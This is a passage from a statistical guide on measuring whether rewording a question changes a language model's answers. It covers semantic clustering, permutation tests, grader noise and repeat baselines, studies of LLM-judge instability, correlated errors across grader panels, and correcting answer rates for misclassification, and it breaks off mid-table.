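False splits also reduce the power to detect a real shift, even if they affect both wordings equally. If answers are sorted correctly into two categories, detecting a fall in the "yes" rate from 0.70 to 0.60 with 80 percent power takes about 353 answers per wording. If false splits spread the same answers over ten clusters, a chi-square test needs about 700 per wording, because chance differences can arise in all ten.

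Small samples bias entropy in the other direction because they miss rare meanings. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) show that entropy calculated from about ten answers tends to be too low. They point out that frequent false splits may still make the final estimate too high. A tester who compares entropies between wordings should at least use equal sample sizes. Even then, the comparison can miss a reversal from 70 percent "yes" to 30 percent "yes", because both have the same entropy. Comparing how often each cluster occurs avoids this problem.

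### How well the clusters match human judgement

McCabe and colleagues compared several clustering methods with one person's judgement. They used 131 questions with more than one right answer, such as "Name a continent on Earth", and sampled 100 responses to each from GPT-4o-mini. The annotator sorted the responses by meaning. For questions whose responses had several meanings, the results included:

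| Method | Pairwise agreement | Normalized mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment, entailment model | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| Mutual entailment, GPT-4o-mini as judge | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Embeddings, narrow radius (0.05) | 0.82 | 0.71 |
| Embeddings, wide radius (0.15) | 0.66 | 0.27 |

Pairwise agreement is the share of response pairs that the method and the annotator both group together or both keep apart. Normalized mutual information measures how much information one grouping gives about the other, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The embedding methods group responses whose embeddings are within a chosen distance of each other.

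Both entailment methods disagreed with the annotator on about 15 percent of pairs. That is a high rate for answers that are mostly a word or a short sentence, though a second annotator would also have disagreed with the first on some pairs. The embedding method did nearly as well with a narrow radius but much worse with a wide one, so using it requires labelled answers to choose the radius.

Pairwise agreement doesn't distinguish false merges from false splits. Chejarla examined only merges, using short answers to trivia and search questions. A small entailment model merged 9,812 of 297,463 pairs of answers. In a random sample of 200 merged pairs, 175 were acceptable, 9 were debatable and 16 (8 percent) were clearly wrong. Ten of the 16 were pairs of short names, such as "kiwano" and "kiwi", or the children's characters "bagpuss" and "casper".

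That 8 percent is a share of the merged pairs, not the false-match rate in the formula above. If 8 percent of all 9,812 merges were wrong, there would be about 785 false merges. That is a false-match rate of about 0.3 percent of the roughly 288,000 pairs that could have had different meanings. The rate would be higher if many of the pairs the model kept apart meant the same thing, which the audit did not check. If errors were independent, a rate of 0.3 percent would still join two clusters of 20 about 70 percent of the time under the rule that links every match.

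The estimate is rough because a single rater labelled only 200 pairs. With a sample that small, the true share of wrong merges could plausibly be from 5 to 13 percent. Chejarla expects a larger entailment model to avoid most of these mistakes.

For short answers, a simpler method may work as well. Chejarla's main analysis counted answers as the same only if they were identical apart from capitalization, punctuation and articles. This method separates "yale" from "yale university", but it can't merge "kiwano" with "kiwi". With entailment instead, agreement between answers predicted correctness slightly less well, by 1.1 to 2.6 points for the methods tested. Chejarla did not measure whether entailment's false merges caused the drop.

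Hoche and colleagues tried to improve the way of comparing answers. They trained an embedding model on answers from Llama-3.1-8B to place two correct answers to a question close together and a correct and an incorrect answer far apart. The model receives the question as well as the answer. They used this model in place of the usual comparison in seven uncertainty measures, and tested each measure on 18 combinations of models and datasets. The measures became better at identifying wrong answers in 120 of the 126 cases.

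The probability that semantic entropy gave a random wrong answer a higher uncertainty score than a random right one rose from 0.61 to 0.73. This is indirect evidence about the clusters, because it measures how well they predict errors rather than how well they match human groupings. The increase fits the low scores that entailment models gave to equivalent answers of different lengths.

The training assumes that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a continent", and the question about school start times has no correct answer. A tester would have to check such a model against human labels before using it to judge opinions.

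### Testing the clusters by shuffling the wordings

Clusters come from the data, and many contain only a few answers, so the usual formulas for a chi-square test can be unreliable. A permutation test avoids them:

1. Pool the answers to both wordings, remove the labels that show which wording produced each one, and put the answers in random order.
2. Cluster the pooled answers.
3. Restore the labels, count how many answers to each wording fall in each cluster, and calculate the chi-square statistic.
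4. Shuffle the labels among the answers, keeping the clusters and the number of answers per wording fixed, and calculate the statistic again.
5. Repeat step 4 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original, counting the original as one of them.

The clusters depend on the order in which the answers are processed, so that order should be random. If all the answers to wording A came first, they would supply most of the representatives, and the clusters could differ between wordings for that reason alone. Every answer given to the entailment model should also follow the same version of the question, because using each answer's own wording would reveal which wording produced it.

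For example, suppose a model gives 20 answers to each wording of the question about start times. Under wording A, 15 answers are 9 a.m. and 5 are 10 a.m. Under wording B, 9 are 9 a.m. and 11 are 10 a.m. About 10.5 percent of all shuffles of the answers between the two wordings give a division at least this uneven, so the test does not reject the null hypothesis at a threshold of 0.05.

This test keeps the false-positive rate at or below 5 percent however bad the clusters are, as long as the answers are independent and the texts have the same distribution under both wordings. Each answer is then equally likely to have come from either wording, so any shuffle of the labels is as likely as the original. False merges and false splits can only reduce the test's power.

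Errors in judging whether two answers mean the same can leave the test unable to detect any difference, however large. If every answer forms its own cluster, as nearly happened with the military recommendations, every shuffle gives the same chi-square statistic, so the p-value is 1. The p-value is also 1 if all the answers form one cluster.

The guarantee does not cover the weaker null hypothesis that the meanings, but not necessarily the texts, have the same distribution. For example, a model might recommend 9 a.m. every time under both wordings, but add a reason in 10 percent of its answers to wording A and 30 percent of its answers to wording B. If an entailment model puts the answers with reasons in a separate cluster, that cluster's share of answers differs by 20 percentage points between the wordings. With 100 answers per wording, the test would reject about 95 percent of the time.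 The rejection would be correct about the texts, but every answer recommends the same start time. To find out whether the meanings also differ, the tester needs human labels for a sample of the answers to each wording.

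## Agreement between pairs of answers and the grader's own instability

Uniform error leaves a consistent model's recorded "yes" rates equal, but it raises the flip rate, the share of answer pairs in which the category changes. The flip rate rises because the extractor sometimes puts two answers with the same meaning in different categories.

### How misreadings create disagreement

Suppose a tester asks a model 1,000 yes/no questions, including the school question, each in two wordings, A and B. The extractor misreads a "yes" or a "no" with the same probability e, and its errors on the two answers to a question are independent. Let d be the true disagreement, the share of pairs whose answers differ in meaning.

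- If two answers agree, their recorded categories differ when the extractor misreads exactly one of them. The probability of this is 2e(1 − e).
- If two answers disagree, their recorded categories differ unless the extractor misreads exactly one of them. The probability of this is 1 − 2e(1 − e).

Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

recorded disagreement = (1 − d) × 2e(1 − e) + d × [1 − 2e(1 − e)] = 2e(1 − e) + d(1 − 2e)²

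With an error rate of 5 percent and a true disagreement of 2 percent, the recorded disagreement is 0.095 + 0.016, or about 11 percent. The model changed its answer to 20 of the 1,000 questions, but the tester counts about 111 changes, including about 93 pairs whose answers actually agree.

| Error rate | Recorded, if true disagreement is 0% | Recorded, if 2% | Recorded, if 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
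| 1% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 11.6% |
| 2% | 3.9% | 5.8% | 13.1% |
| 5% | 9.5% | 11.1% | 17.6% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 19.3% | 24.4% |

Even an extractor that is right 99 percent of the time can make a true disagreement rate of 2 percent measure nearly twice as high. Errors add less when the answers themselves vary a lot. Two random answers to the school question disagree 42 percent of the time, and an error rate of 5 percent raises the measured rate only to 43.5 percent.

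### Subtracting a repeat baseline

To remove the false disagreement, the tester can ask all 1,000 questions again in the same wording and count the disagreements between the two runs. If b is the true disagreement between runs, the same formula applies with b in place of d. The term 2e(1 − e) cancels in the subtraction:

recorded disagreement − repeat baseline = (d − b)(1 − 2e)²

If the model's answers never change in meaning between runs, the baseline is 9.5 percent and the difference is 11.1 − 9.5 = 1.6 points, or 81 percent of the true 2 points. At an error rate of 10 percent, 64 percent would remain, and at 20 percent only 36 percent. Youden's J equals 1 − 2e here, where e is the error rate, so errors multiply a difference in disagreement by J², but a difference in "yes" rates only by J.

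The baseline should come from both wordings. Suppose that rewording the school question raises the "yes" rate from 0.70 to 0.80, and that the extractor makes no mistakes. Two answers to wording A disagree 42 percent of the time, two answers to wording B disagree 32 percent of the time, and an answer to A disagrees with an answer to B 38 percent of the time. A tester who subtracts only the baseline for A gets −4 points, as if rewording made the answers more alike. Subtracting the average of the two baselines, 37 percent, gives a difference of 1 point.

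With two categories, this difference is the square of the gap in "yes" rates, so a 10-point gap becomes 1 point of disagreement. If each answer belongs to only one pair, the test needs about 37,000 pairs of each kind to detect that point with 80 percent power, while comparing the "yes" rates takes about 290 answers per wording. A test that uses every possible pair avoids most of this loss. Pairing makes more sense with many questions and few answers to each, because changes in opposite directions across questions would cancel in the overall "yes" rate.

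### Sampling again or grading again

A tester can repeat two different steps, and the resulting baselines measure different kinds of noise:

| What the tester repeats | Noise in the baseline |
|---|---|
| Asks the same wording again and grades the new answer | the model's randomness and the grader's errors |
| Grades the same answer again | only the grader's randomness |

A test of whether rewording a question changes a model's answers needs a baseline from new answers to the same wording. For the school question, with an error rate of 5 percent, recorded disagreement is 43.5 percent both between wordings and in this baseline, so the difference is correctly zero. If the tester instead graded the same answers twice, the baseline would be at most 9.5 percent. Subtracting it would leave at least 34 points, which the tester might wrongly attribute to the rewording.

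Grading the same answers again still helps measure how much noise the grader adds. For *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, GPT-4o Mini graded 200 answers per task ten times on each measure. The 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These widths were small compared with the range of scores across all models, but similar to the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

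A grader can be inaccurate even when its repeated gradings rarely disagree. If it misreads the same 5 percent of answers in the same way every time, the disagreement is zero. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) therefore measures stability separately from agreement with human ratings. In that study, two small models graded every response three times.

Setting the grader's randomness to zero reduces the noise but may not remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to each of 29 tasks, 50 times per task. At the default setting, 13.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9 percent of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's own most frequent verdict on the task. With randomness at zero and ten repeats per task, the figures were 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Two gradings differ from each other more often than one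 grading differs from the majority. If 20 percent of verdicts go against the majority, two verdicts picked at random differ 32 percent of the time.

### When the errors are not independent

The formula for recorded disagreement doesn't hold if errors on the two answers are related. For example, a deterministic grader gives identical texts identical labels, so it can't create disagreement between two copies of the same answer, even if both labels are wrong.

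This can make the repeat baseline too low. Suppose a model produces identical text whenever the tester repeats a wording, but phrases the same answer differently under wording A than under wording B. With a deterministic grader, the baseline is zero. If the grader's errors on the two phrasings are independent, the recorded disagreement between wordings is still 11.1 percent, and subtracting the baseline removes none of the false disagreement.

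Models often vary their text even at a randomness setting of zero, but two answers to the same wording will probably resemble each other more than answers to different wordings. If the errors on two answers have a correlation of ρ, the extractor records a difference between agreeing answers with probability

2e(1 − e)(1 − ρ)

Suppose the error rate is 5 percent, and the correlation between errors is 0.8 within a wording and 0.5 between wordings. A perfectly consistent model would then have a recorded disagreement of 1.9 percent within a wording, which is the baseline, and 4.8 percent between wordings. The difference of 2.9 points comes entirely from the errors, even though the error rate is the same under both wordings. More repeats would not remove it, so the tester needs human labels for some of the answers.

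### One answer at a time or two side by side

Instead of grading each answer separately, the tester can show the grader both answers and ask whether they mean the same, so that the grader makes one decision instead of two. If the grader wrongly marks 5 percent of agreeing pairs as different and 5 percent of disagreeing pairs as the same, a true disagreement of 2 percent is recorded as 6.8 percent. Grading the answers separately with the same error rate would record it as 11.1 percent. After subtracting a baseline, 90 percent of the effect remains instead of 81 percent. This advantage depends on the grader comparing answers as accurately as it grades them separately, which the tester would have to check.

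Showing the grader both answers can also let one answer affect the other's label. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate the coherence and factual consistency of news summaries in a single output. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human ratings. GPT-4 was rating two qualities of one summary rather than categorizing two answers, but a grader that labels both answers in one output may similarly repeat its first label, which would hide real disagreement between the answers.

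In Yagubyan's study, the models also scored each response separately 50 times. The average scores of the two responses differed by only 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the models often chose a winner when they saw the responses together. Single scores were also noisy, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the small differences in average scores don't prove that separate grading is more reliable.

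GPT-4o-mini preferred the response labelled A on 21 of the 29 tasks. Yagubyan attributes this mainly to a preference for the response shown first, but notes that GPT-4o-mini had also written all the A responses, so it may have preferred its own style. A tester who compares answers side by side should grade each pair in both orders, including the pairs in the repeat baseline.

For a question with fixed categories, such as "yes" and "no", separate grading is usually better because it also shows how often each category occurs. Side-by-side grading is more useful for open questions.

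### JudgeSense and the wording of the grading instructions

A grader's labels can also depend on how the tester words the instructions. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this for 25 graders from eight vendors, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba but not OpenAI. They reworded only the grader's instructions and kept the graded text the same, so the results show how stable the graders are, not whether rewording a question changes a tested model's answers. Grader stability matters more now that many testers use graders to avoid the errors of rigid scoring.

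The benchmark has 880 items with human labels:

| Task | Items | What the grader decides |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 250 | whether a statement is correct (yes or no) |
| Coherence | 250 | how well a summary holds together (1 to 5) |
| Relevance | 250 | which of two passages better answers a query |
| Preference | 130 | which of two responses is better |

Each item comes with two versions of the instruction. For factuality, one asks whether the statement is "factually correct" and the other asks whether it is "accurate". The grader judges each item twice under each version, giving four verdicts. Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate how often the verdict is the same under both versions and subtract how often it is the same when they repeat a version. For the relevance and preference tasks, they also swap the order of the two texts.

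Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks:

| Task | Graders included | Loss of agreement (points) | Standard error (points) | Loss above 2 points established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 19 | 18.1 | 2.6 | yes |
| Factuality | 24 | 5.7 | 1.2 | yes |
| Preference | 20 | 4.5 | 1.2 | no |
| Relevance | 24 | 3.4 | 1.0 | no |

The standard errors allow for similarities between graders from the same vendor, which probably share training data and methods. Seven of the 25 graders came from one vendor. If Bellibatlu and colleagues had treated all the graders as independent, the standard errors would have been smaller by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6, and all four tasks would have passed the test for a loss above 2 points. They disclose that they chose the 2-point threshold after seeing the first grader's results.

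They test against 2 points because, with enough data, a test against zero would reject for almost any grader. Their measure estimates minus half the sum of the squared differences between the verdict probabilities under the two versions, which is below zero whenever the probabilities differ at all. With two categories, this is minus the squared gap derived earlier for the school question.

Much of the large loss on coherence comes from its five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the ratings into high (4 or 5) and low (1 to 3), the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. This was still the largest of the four losses, but only about 1.3 times the loss on factuality.

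The results are a reason to keep the grading prompt identical for every answer in a consistency test, including any copy of the question in the prompt. JudgeSense suggests that rewording the prompt could change a few percent of two-category verdicts. These changes may partly cancel out in the "yes" rates, but they would all add to the flip rate.

### The rule about low baselines

Bellibatlu and colleagues do not interpret a grader's result on a task if the grader agrees with itself less than 90 percent of the time when they repeat an instruction. This rule excludes 11 of the 98 results. They introduced it because rewording an instruction can't lower agreement much further when a grader already contradicts itself often, so a noisy grader can look stable. In an early trial with a wrong setting, self-agreement was 86.4 percent and the effect of rewording disappeared entirely.

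They acknowledge that they set the rule after that trial and that it selects results by self-agreement, which is part of the measure. The rule increases their largest effect, the loss on coherence, from 15.8 points to 18.1. It also raises the loss on preference from 4.2 to 4.5, lowers the loss on relevance from 3.9 to 3.4, and leaves factuality unchanged. Their overall conclusions are the same with or without the rule.

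The formula for recorded disagreement can be used to judge the cutoff. If the baseline disagreement r comes entirely from independent errors at rate e on a two-category verdict, the share of the effect that remains is (1 − 2e)², which equals 1 − 2r. At 90 percent self-agreement, 80 percent of the effect would remain, and at 86.4 percent, 73 percent would. Noise of this kind therefore could not have hidden the whole effect in the trial.

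Another comparison in JudgeSense suggests that real noise does more damage. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both directly and through an agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty and did not let them control the randomness. The last column below is the loss that independent errors would predict from the drop in self-agreement:

| Task | Self-agreement, direct | Loss, direct | Self-agreement, harness | Loss, harness | Predicted loss, harness |
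|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 100.0% | 4.4 | 91.0% | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Preference | 96.5% | 8.1 | 88.1% | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Relevance | 99.0% | 5.8 | 82.9% | 2.9 | 3.9 |

The loss was smaller than predicted on all three tasks. Chance may explain part of this, because each task has at most 250 items. Another likely reason is that noise mostly affects borderline items, which are also the items whose verdicts rewording tends to change. A self-agreement of 90 percent therefore does not guarantee that most of the effect survives.

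Parsing failures can also lower a grader's self-agreement. On relevance, the parser could not read 32.7 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's replies to one set of instructions and 12.2 percent of its replies to the other. JudgeSense counts an unreadable reply as a disagreement, so this grader's apparent loss of 15.8 points is weak evidence about its judgement. The 90 percent rule excludes it.

### The withdrawn first version

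Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. It had only 75 items, which the authors had written into the code but described as taken from benchmarks. The correct option always came first in two-option tasks, so a grader that always answered "A" looked perfect.

One factuality instruction also reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no" by asking whether a response contained errors. A grader that correctly answered "yes" to one version and "no" to the other appeared to contradict itself. This produced nearly the same flip rate for every grader, which helped to identify the fault, since real instability would normally vary between models.

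The new version also withdraws the claim, based on three models from one vendor, that the task matters more than the choice of grader. It still assumes that the paired instructions ask for the same judgement. An automated check confirmed that they request the same labels in the same direction, but no independent person or model assessed whether they mean the same thing.

### Prompt Lottery and the choice of baseline

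In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested each grading instruction and four paraphrases of it by Claude 3 Opus on five models and 12 datasets. They kept the randomness setting close to zero. When they ran the same instruction five times on 100 samples per model, 89.8 percent of the verdicts matched (kappa 0.89).

Agreement was far lower with reworded instructions. The paper's text gives a kappa of 0.24, but its table of results by task and model gives an average of 0.40. In the table, agreement was highest for judging whether an answer was grounded in the evidence (0.69) and lowest for rating the overall quality of dialogue (0.26). Ten human annotators given the same reworded instructions had a kappa of 0.80.

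Rewording could also change which model ranked first. Subasic and colleagues had one grader rank four models under all five versions. For correctness on SQuAD v2, a set of reading questions, 43.3 percent of the rank positions changed between versions, and GPT-4o placed anywhere from first to third. On one set of dialogues, the ranking never changed.

Some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in meaning. For example, "clear and easy to comprehend" in one paraphrase is arguably a higher standard for a response than "understandable" in the original instruction. Human annotators rated how well the paired instructions matched in the task they required, and the average score was only 76 out of 100.

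The baseline also depends heavily on the randomness setting. At 0.7, identical runs had a kappa of only 0.39, about as low as the average for reworded instructions at a setting near zero. A tester who reworded the instructions at 0.7 but used the baseline from the near-zero setting could mistake sampling noise for an effect of rewording.

### Repeated gradings and panels of graders

Combining several gradings of an answer removes most of the errors that vary at random. If a grader has an independent 5 percent chance of misreading an answer on each attempt, the majority of three gradings is wrong only 0.7 percent of the time. The share of agreeing pairs wrongly graded as disagreeing then falls from 9.5 to 1.4 percent.

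Grading an answer repeatedly does not help if the grader misreads it every time. If such answers make up 3 percent of the total, the error rate can't fall below 3 percent, and false disagreement stays at 5.8 percent or more unless the errors on paired answers are correlated. Yagubyan found that the majority verdict from 11 gradings matched the majority verdict from 50 with an average probability of 95 percent. The verdict from 50 gradings is the grader's own settled verdict, which may still be wrong.

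Varying the grading instructions can remove errors that depend on one phrasing. Subasic and colleagues averaged ratings over five versions of the instruction and found correlations with human ratings of 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54 on three datasets, compared with 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49 for the original instruction alone. They caution that the gain may come from grading five times rather than from varying the instructions, and that the five gradings may share errors because they come from the same model.

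The best method, with correlations of 0.63, 0.62 and 0.55, required more than half of the versions to agree. For ratings on a scale, this happened in only 58.7 percent of cases. Using the average for the remaining cases lowered the correlations to 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52, below simple averaging on two of the three datasets. Much of the method's apparent advantage may therefore come from leaving out the hard cases. In a consistency test, leaving them out could remove more answers from whichever wording produces more hedging.

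Different models can correct each other's mistakes only to the extent that they make different ones. If k graders have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent graders. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families that judged entailment between pairs of texts. On 1,000 items, the average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were worth about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, no number of graders could be worth more than about 2.6.

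The panel's majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. On two other datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Kohli identified the best model from the same human labels, so a tester without labels would not know which to use. Kohli also chose many items on which people disagree, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority readings. Still, even unanimous verdicts needed checking, because all nine models gave the same label to 319 items and were wrong on 9.1 percent of them.

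More accurate models do not necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an error correlation of 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 when they chose the better of two responses. The three models' average accuracy was 92 percent, but together they were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent graders. Small open models made more mistakes, but their errors had a correlation of only 0.20.

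Evidence is mixed on whether to choose graders from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports higher correlations between models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues found little difference, with a correlation of 0.42 for leading models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Even using a different type of grader may not help much, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and cheaper graders called decision models.

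A tester who uses a panel of graders should combine their labels into one result per answer before running the test, because ten graders who each label 2,000 answers produce 20,000 labels but the sample is still 2,000 answers. Hossain and colleagues compared two sets of responses in repeated samples of 100 pairs, each labelled by ten graders. They found a significant result in 79 percent of the samples when they treated every label as a separate observation, and in 52 percent when they counted each pair once.

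Even a correct count can't protect against wording-dependent error if every grader on the panel shares it.

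## Correcting a comparison with measured error rates

A tester who knows how often the extractor misreads answers to each wording of a question can estimate the true answer rates from the recorded ones. This removes the false gap that wording-dependent errors create. Measuring these error rates requires a validation set for each wording, which is a set of answers that both human readers and the extractor have labelled. Validation sets are usually small, so the corrected gap is less certain than the recorded one, and the test has to allow for this.

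### Solving for the true rate

As derived earlier, the recorded "yes" rate is (1 − specificity) + J × true rate. Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In the example of the false gap, the recorded "yes" rates for the school question were 0.645 under wording A and 0.701 under wording B. The specificity was 0.95 under both, but the sensitivity was 0.90 under A and 0.98 under B. The corrected rates are

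A: (0.645 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.595 / 0.85 = 0.70

B: (0.701 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.651 / 0.93 = 0.70

The correction removes the gap of 5.6 points. It also recovers the real change in the example where the errors hid one. The recorded rates there were both about 0.645, and the same two formulas give the true rates of 0.70 and 0.64.

Each wording needs its own error rates. If the tester used the average sensitivity, 0.94, for both wordings, the false gap would grow to 6.3 points.

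### More than two categories

With several categories, the tester solves several equations at once. Suppose a grader for the school question can also record "no answer given", and has this misclassification matrix:

| True category | Recorded as "yes" | Recorded as "no" | Recorded as no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "no" | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| no answer given | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

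If the grader records 50.5 percent of the answers as "yes", 31.5 percent as "no" and 18 percent as no answer, the true shares y, n and u must satisfy

0.505 = 0.90y + 0.05n + 0.20u

0.315 = 0.05y + 0.90n + 0.10u

0.180 = 0.05y + 0.05n + 0.70u

The only solution is y = 0.50, n = 0.30 and u = 0.20. In matrix notation, if the row p holds the true shares, the row q holds the recorded shares and Π is the matrix, then q = pΠ and therefore

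p = qΠ⁻¹

The inverse Π⁻¹ exists only if Π is square and no row is a weighted sum of the others. The earlier grader had only two labels for three true categories, so its matrix is not square and has no inverse.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, simulated this correction for paper reviews with six grades, from "strong reject" to "strong accept", and a grader that tends to avoid the extremes. Of 1,000 simulated papers, 250 deserved a "weak accept", but the grader gave that grade to about 312 on average. Correction with 200 validated papers brought the estimate down to about 265, but made it vary about five times as much from run to run. A six-by-six matrix has 30 error rates to estimate, and some grades had very few validated papers. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, or assuming that the grader confuses only neighbouring grades.

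### When the correction breaks down

The two-category formula divides by J, so it fails when J is zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out. The closer J is to zero, the more the formula magnifies chance deviations in the recorded rate. A deviation of 1 point becomes 1.2 points when J is 0.85 and 10 points when J is 0.1.

A matrix can be nearly singular (almost impossible to invert) even if most of its entries look good. Suppose the grader in the example recorded uncommitted answers as "yes" 85 percent of the time, as "no" 5 percent of the time and as no answer 10 percent of the time. That row differs from the row for "yes" in only two entries, by 0.05 each. If chance moved 1 percent of the answers from a recorded "yes" to a recorded "no answer", the correction would move 20 percent of the answers between "yes" and uncommitted. Chance deviations of about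 1 percentage point are normal with 2,000 answers, so the tester would need a better grader or would have to merge the two categories.

Corrected rates can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. With a specificity of 0.95, the extractor should record at least 5 percent of the answers as "yes" even if none of them mean "yes". If it records only 4 percent, and its sensitivity is 0.90, the corrected rate is −1.2 percent. A small negative value can be due to chance, but a large one suggests that the measured error rates are wrong for these answers, often because they come from too few labels. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a grader to check whether items recommended by language models were in a catalogue. For the film catalogue MovieLens, the specificity estimate came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

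Many researchers replace negative corrected rates with 0 and those above 1 with 1. This truncation is reasonable for reporting a single rate, but it biases the estimate because it removes errors in only one direction. In 10,000 simulations of COVID-19 antibody surveys, *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) found that the truncated estimator was too high when at most 5 percent of people had antibodies and the specificity was at most 0.95. Without truncation, the bias was always below 0.2 points. Truncation could create a gap between two wordings with different error rates, so a tester should subtract the untruncated rates.

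If the extractor misses every instance of the category, the recorded rate is zero, and no choice of sensitivity can correct it to the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader that flagged no problems in one set of conversations, although there were some.

### The uncertainty of the corrected gap

The recorded gap in the school example has a standard error of about 1.5 points with 2,000 answers per wording. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its average over repeated samples. If the tester knew the error rates exactly, dividing the gap by J would raise the standard error to about 1.7 points. But the tester has to estimate the error rates, and each estimate adds noise to the corrected gap.

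The delta method approximates the total by working out how much a small error in each input changes the result. For one wording, Lee and colleagues derive

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀] / J²

where q is the recorded rate, p the corrected rate, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The number of answers is n, and the validation set has m₁ true "yes" answers and m₀ true "no" answers. The three terms are the contributions of the recorded rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. When the two wordings have separate validation sets, the variance of the gap is the sum of their variances.

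With 100 validated "yes" and 100 validated "no" answers per wording, the standard error of the corrected gap is about 3.3 points. The variance divides up as follows:

| Source of uncertainty | Wording A | Wording B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded rate | 14% | 11% |
| Estimated sensitivity | 55% | 10% |
| Estimated specificity | 5% | 4% |

Three quarters of the variance comes from the validation sets. Collecting 20,000 answers per wording instead of 2,000, or 36,000 more in total, would reduce the standard error only from 3.3 to 2.9 points. Doubling the validation sets with 400 more human labels would reduce it further, to 2.6 points.

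To test the null hypothesis, the tester divides the corrected gap by its standard error and rejects the hypothesis if the result is beyond ±1.96. A consistent model then fails the test about 5 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent without the correction. If the tester treated the estimated error rates as exact and used a standard error of 1.7 points instead of 3.3, a consistent model would fail about a third of the time.

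The correction reduces the test's power. The corrected test would detect a rise in the true "yes" rate from 0.70 to 0.75 only about 33 percent of the time, compared with 94 percent if humans labelled all the answers. It would detect the hidden fall from 0.70 to 0.64 about 43 percent of the time. A tester with good reason to believe that the error rates are the same under both wordings should therefore test the recorded rates and use the correction only to estimate the size of the gap.

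The delta method assumes that the corrected rate follows a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when the validation set is small or the extractor rarely makes mistakes. Rogan and Gladen's confidence interval allows for estimated error rates, but *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that it performs poorly for this reason. Lee and colleagues use a later version that adds one correct and one incorrect reading to each group of validated answers before calculating the interval. When they simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, using 1,000 test answers and 200 validated ones, their 95 percent intervals contained the true rate close to 95 percent of the time. Intervals based on the recorded rate alone almost never did, except at a few true rates where the errors canceled out.

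### Resampling both sets of answers

A bootstrap estimates the same uncertainty by simulation, without a formula for the variance:

1. For each wording, draw 2,000 answers at random from its 2,000 test answers, putting each one back after drawing it, and calculate the recorded "yes" rate.
2. In the same way, draw 100 answers from the wording's validated "yes" answers and 100 from its validated "no" answers, and calculate the sensitivity and specificity.
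3. Correct both recorded rates and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 10,000 times. The range of the middle 95 percent of the gaps is a 95 percent confidence interval, and the tester rejects the null hypothesis if it does not include zero.

The tester resamples the test answers and the validated answers separately because they are separate samples, each with its own noise. Resampling only the test answers would wrongly treat the error rates as exact. If the test has many questions with several answers each, the tester should draw whole questions in step 1, since answers to the same question tend to resemble each other.

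A bootstrap cannot produce an error that the validation set does not contain. If the extractor reads all 20 validated "yes" answers correctly, every resample has a sensitivity of exactly 1, even though the true miss rate could plausibly be up to about 14 percent. Adding one correct and one incorrect reading to each group, as in the interval above, reduces this problem.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how imprecise a correction can be with few labels. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists. One follow-up prompt neutrally asked them to reconsider, and another insisted that the city, film or scientist existed and asked for a direct answer. An automatic scorer recorded whether each response made an unsupported claim. The reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3, so the corrected rates estimate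 how often that model would find an unsupported claim, not how often human readers would.

| Follow-up prompt | Recorded rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate | Rate from reference labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39.7% | 1.000 | 0.960 | 37.2% | 40.0% |
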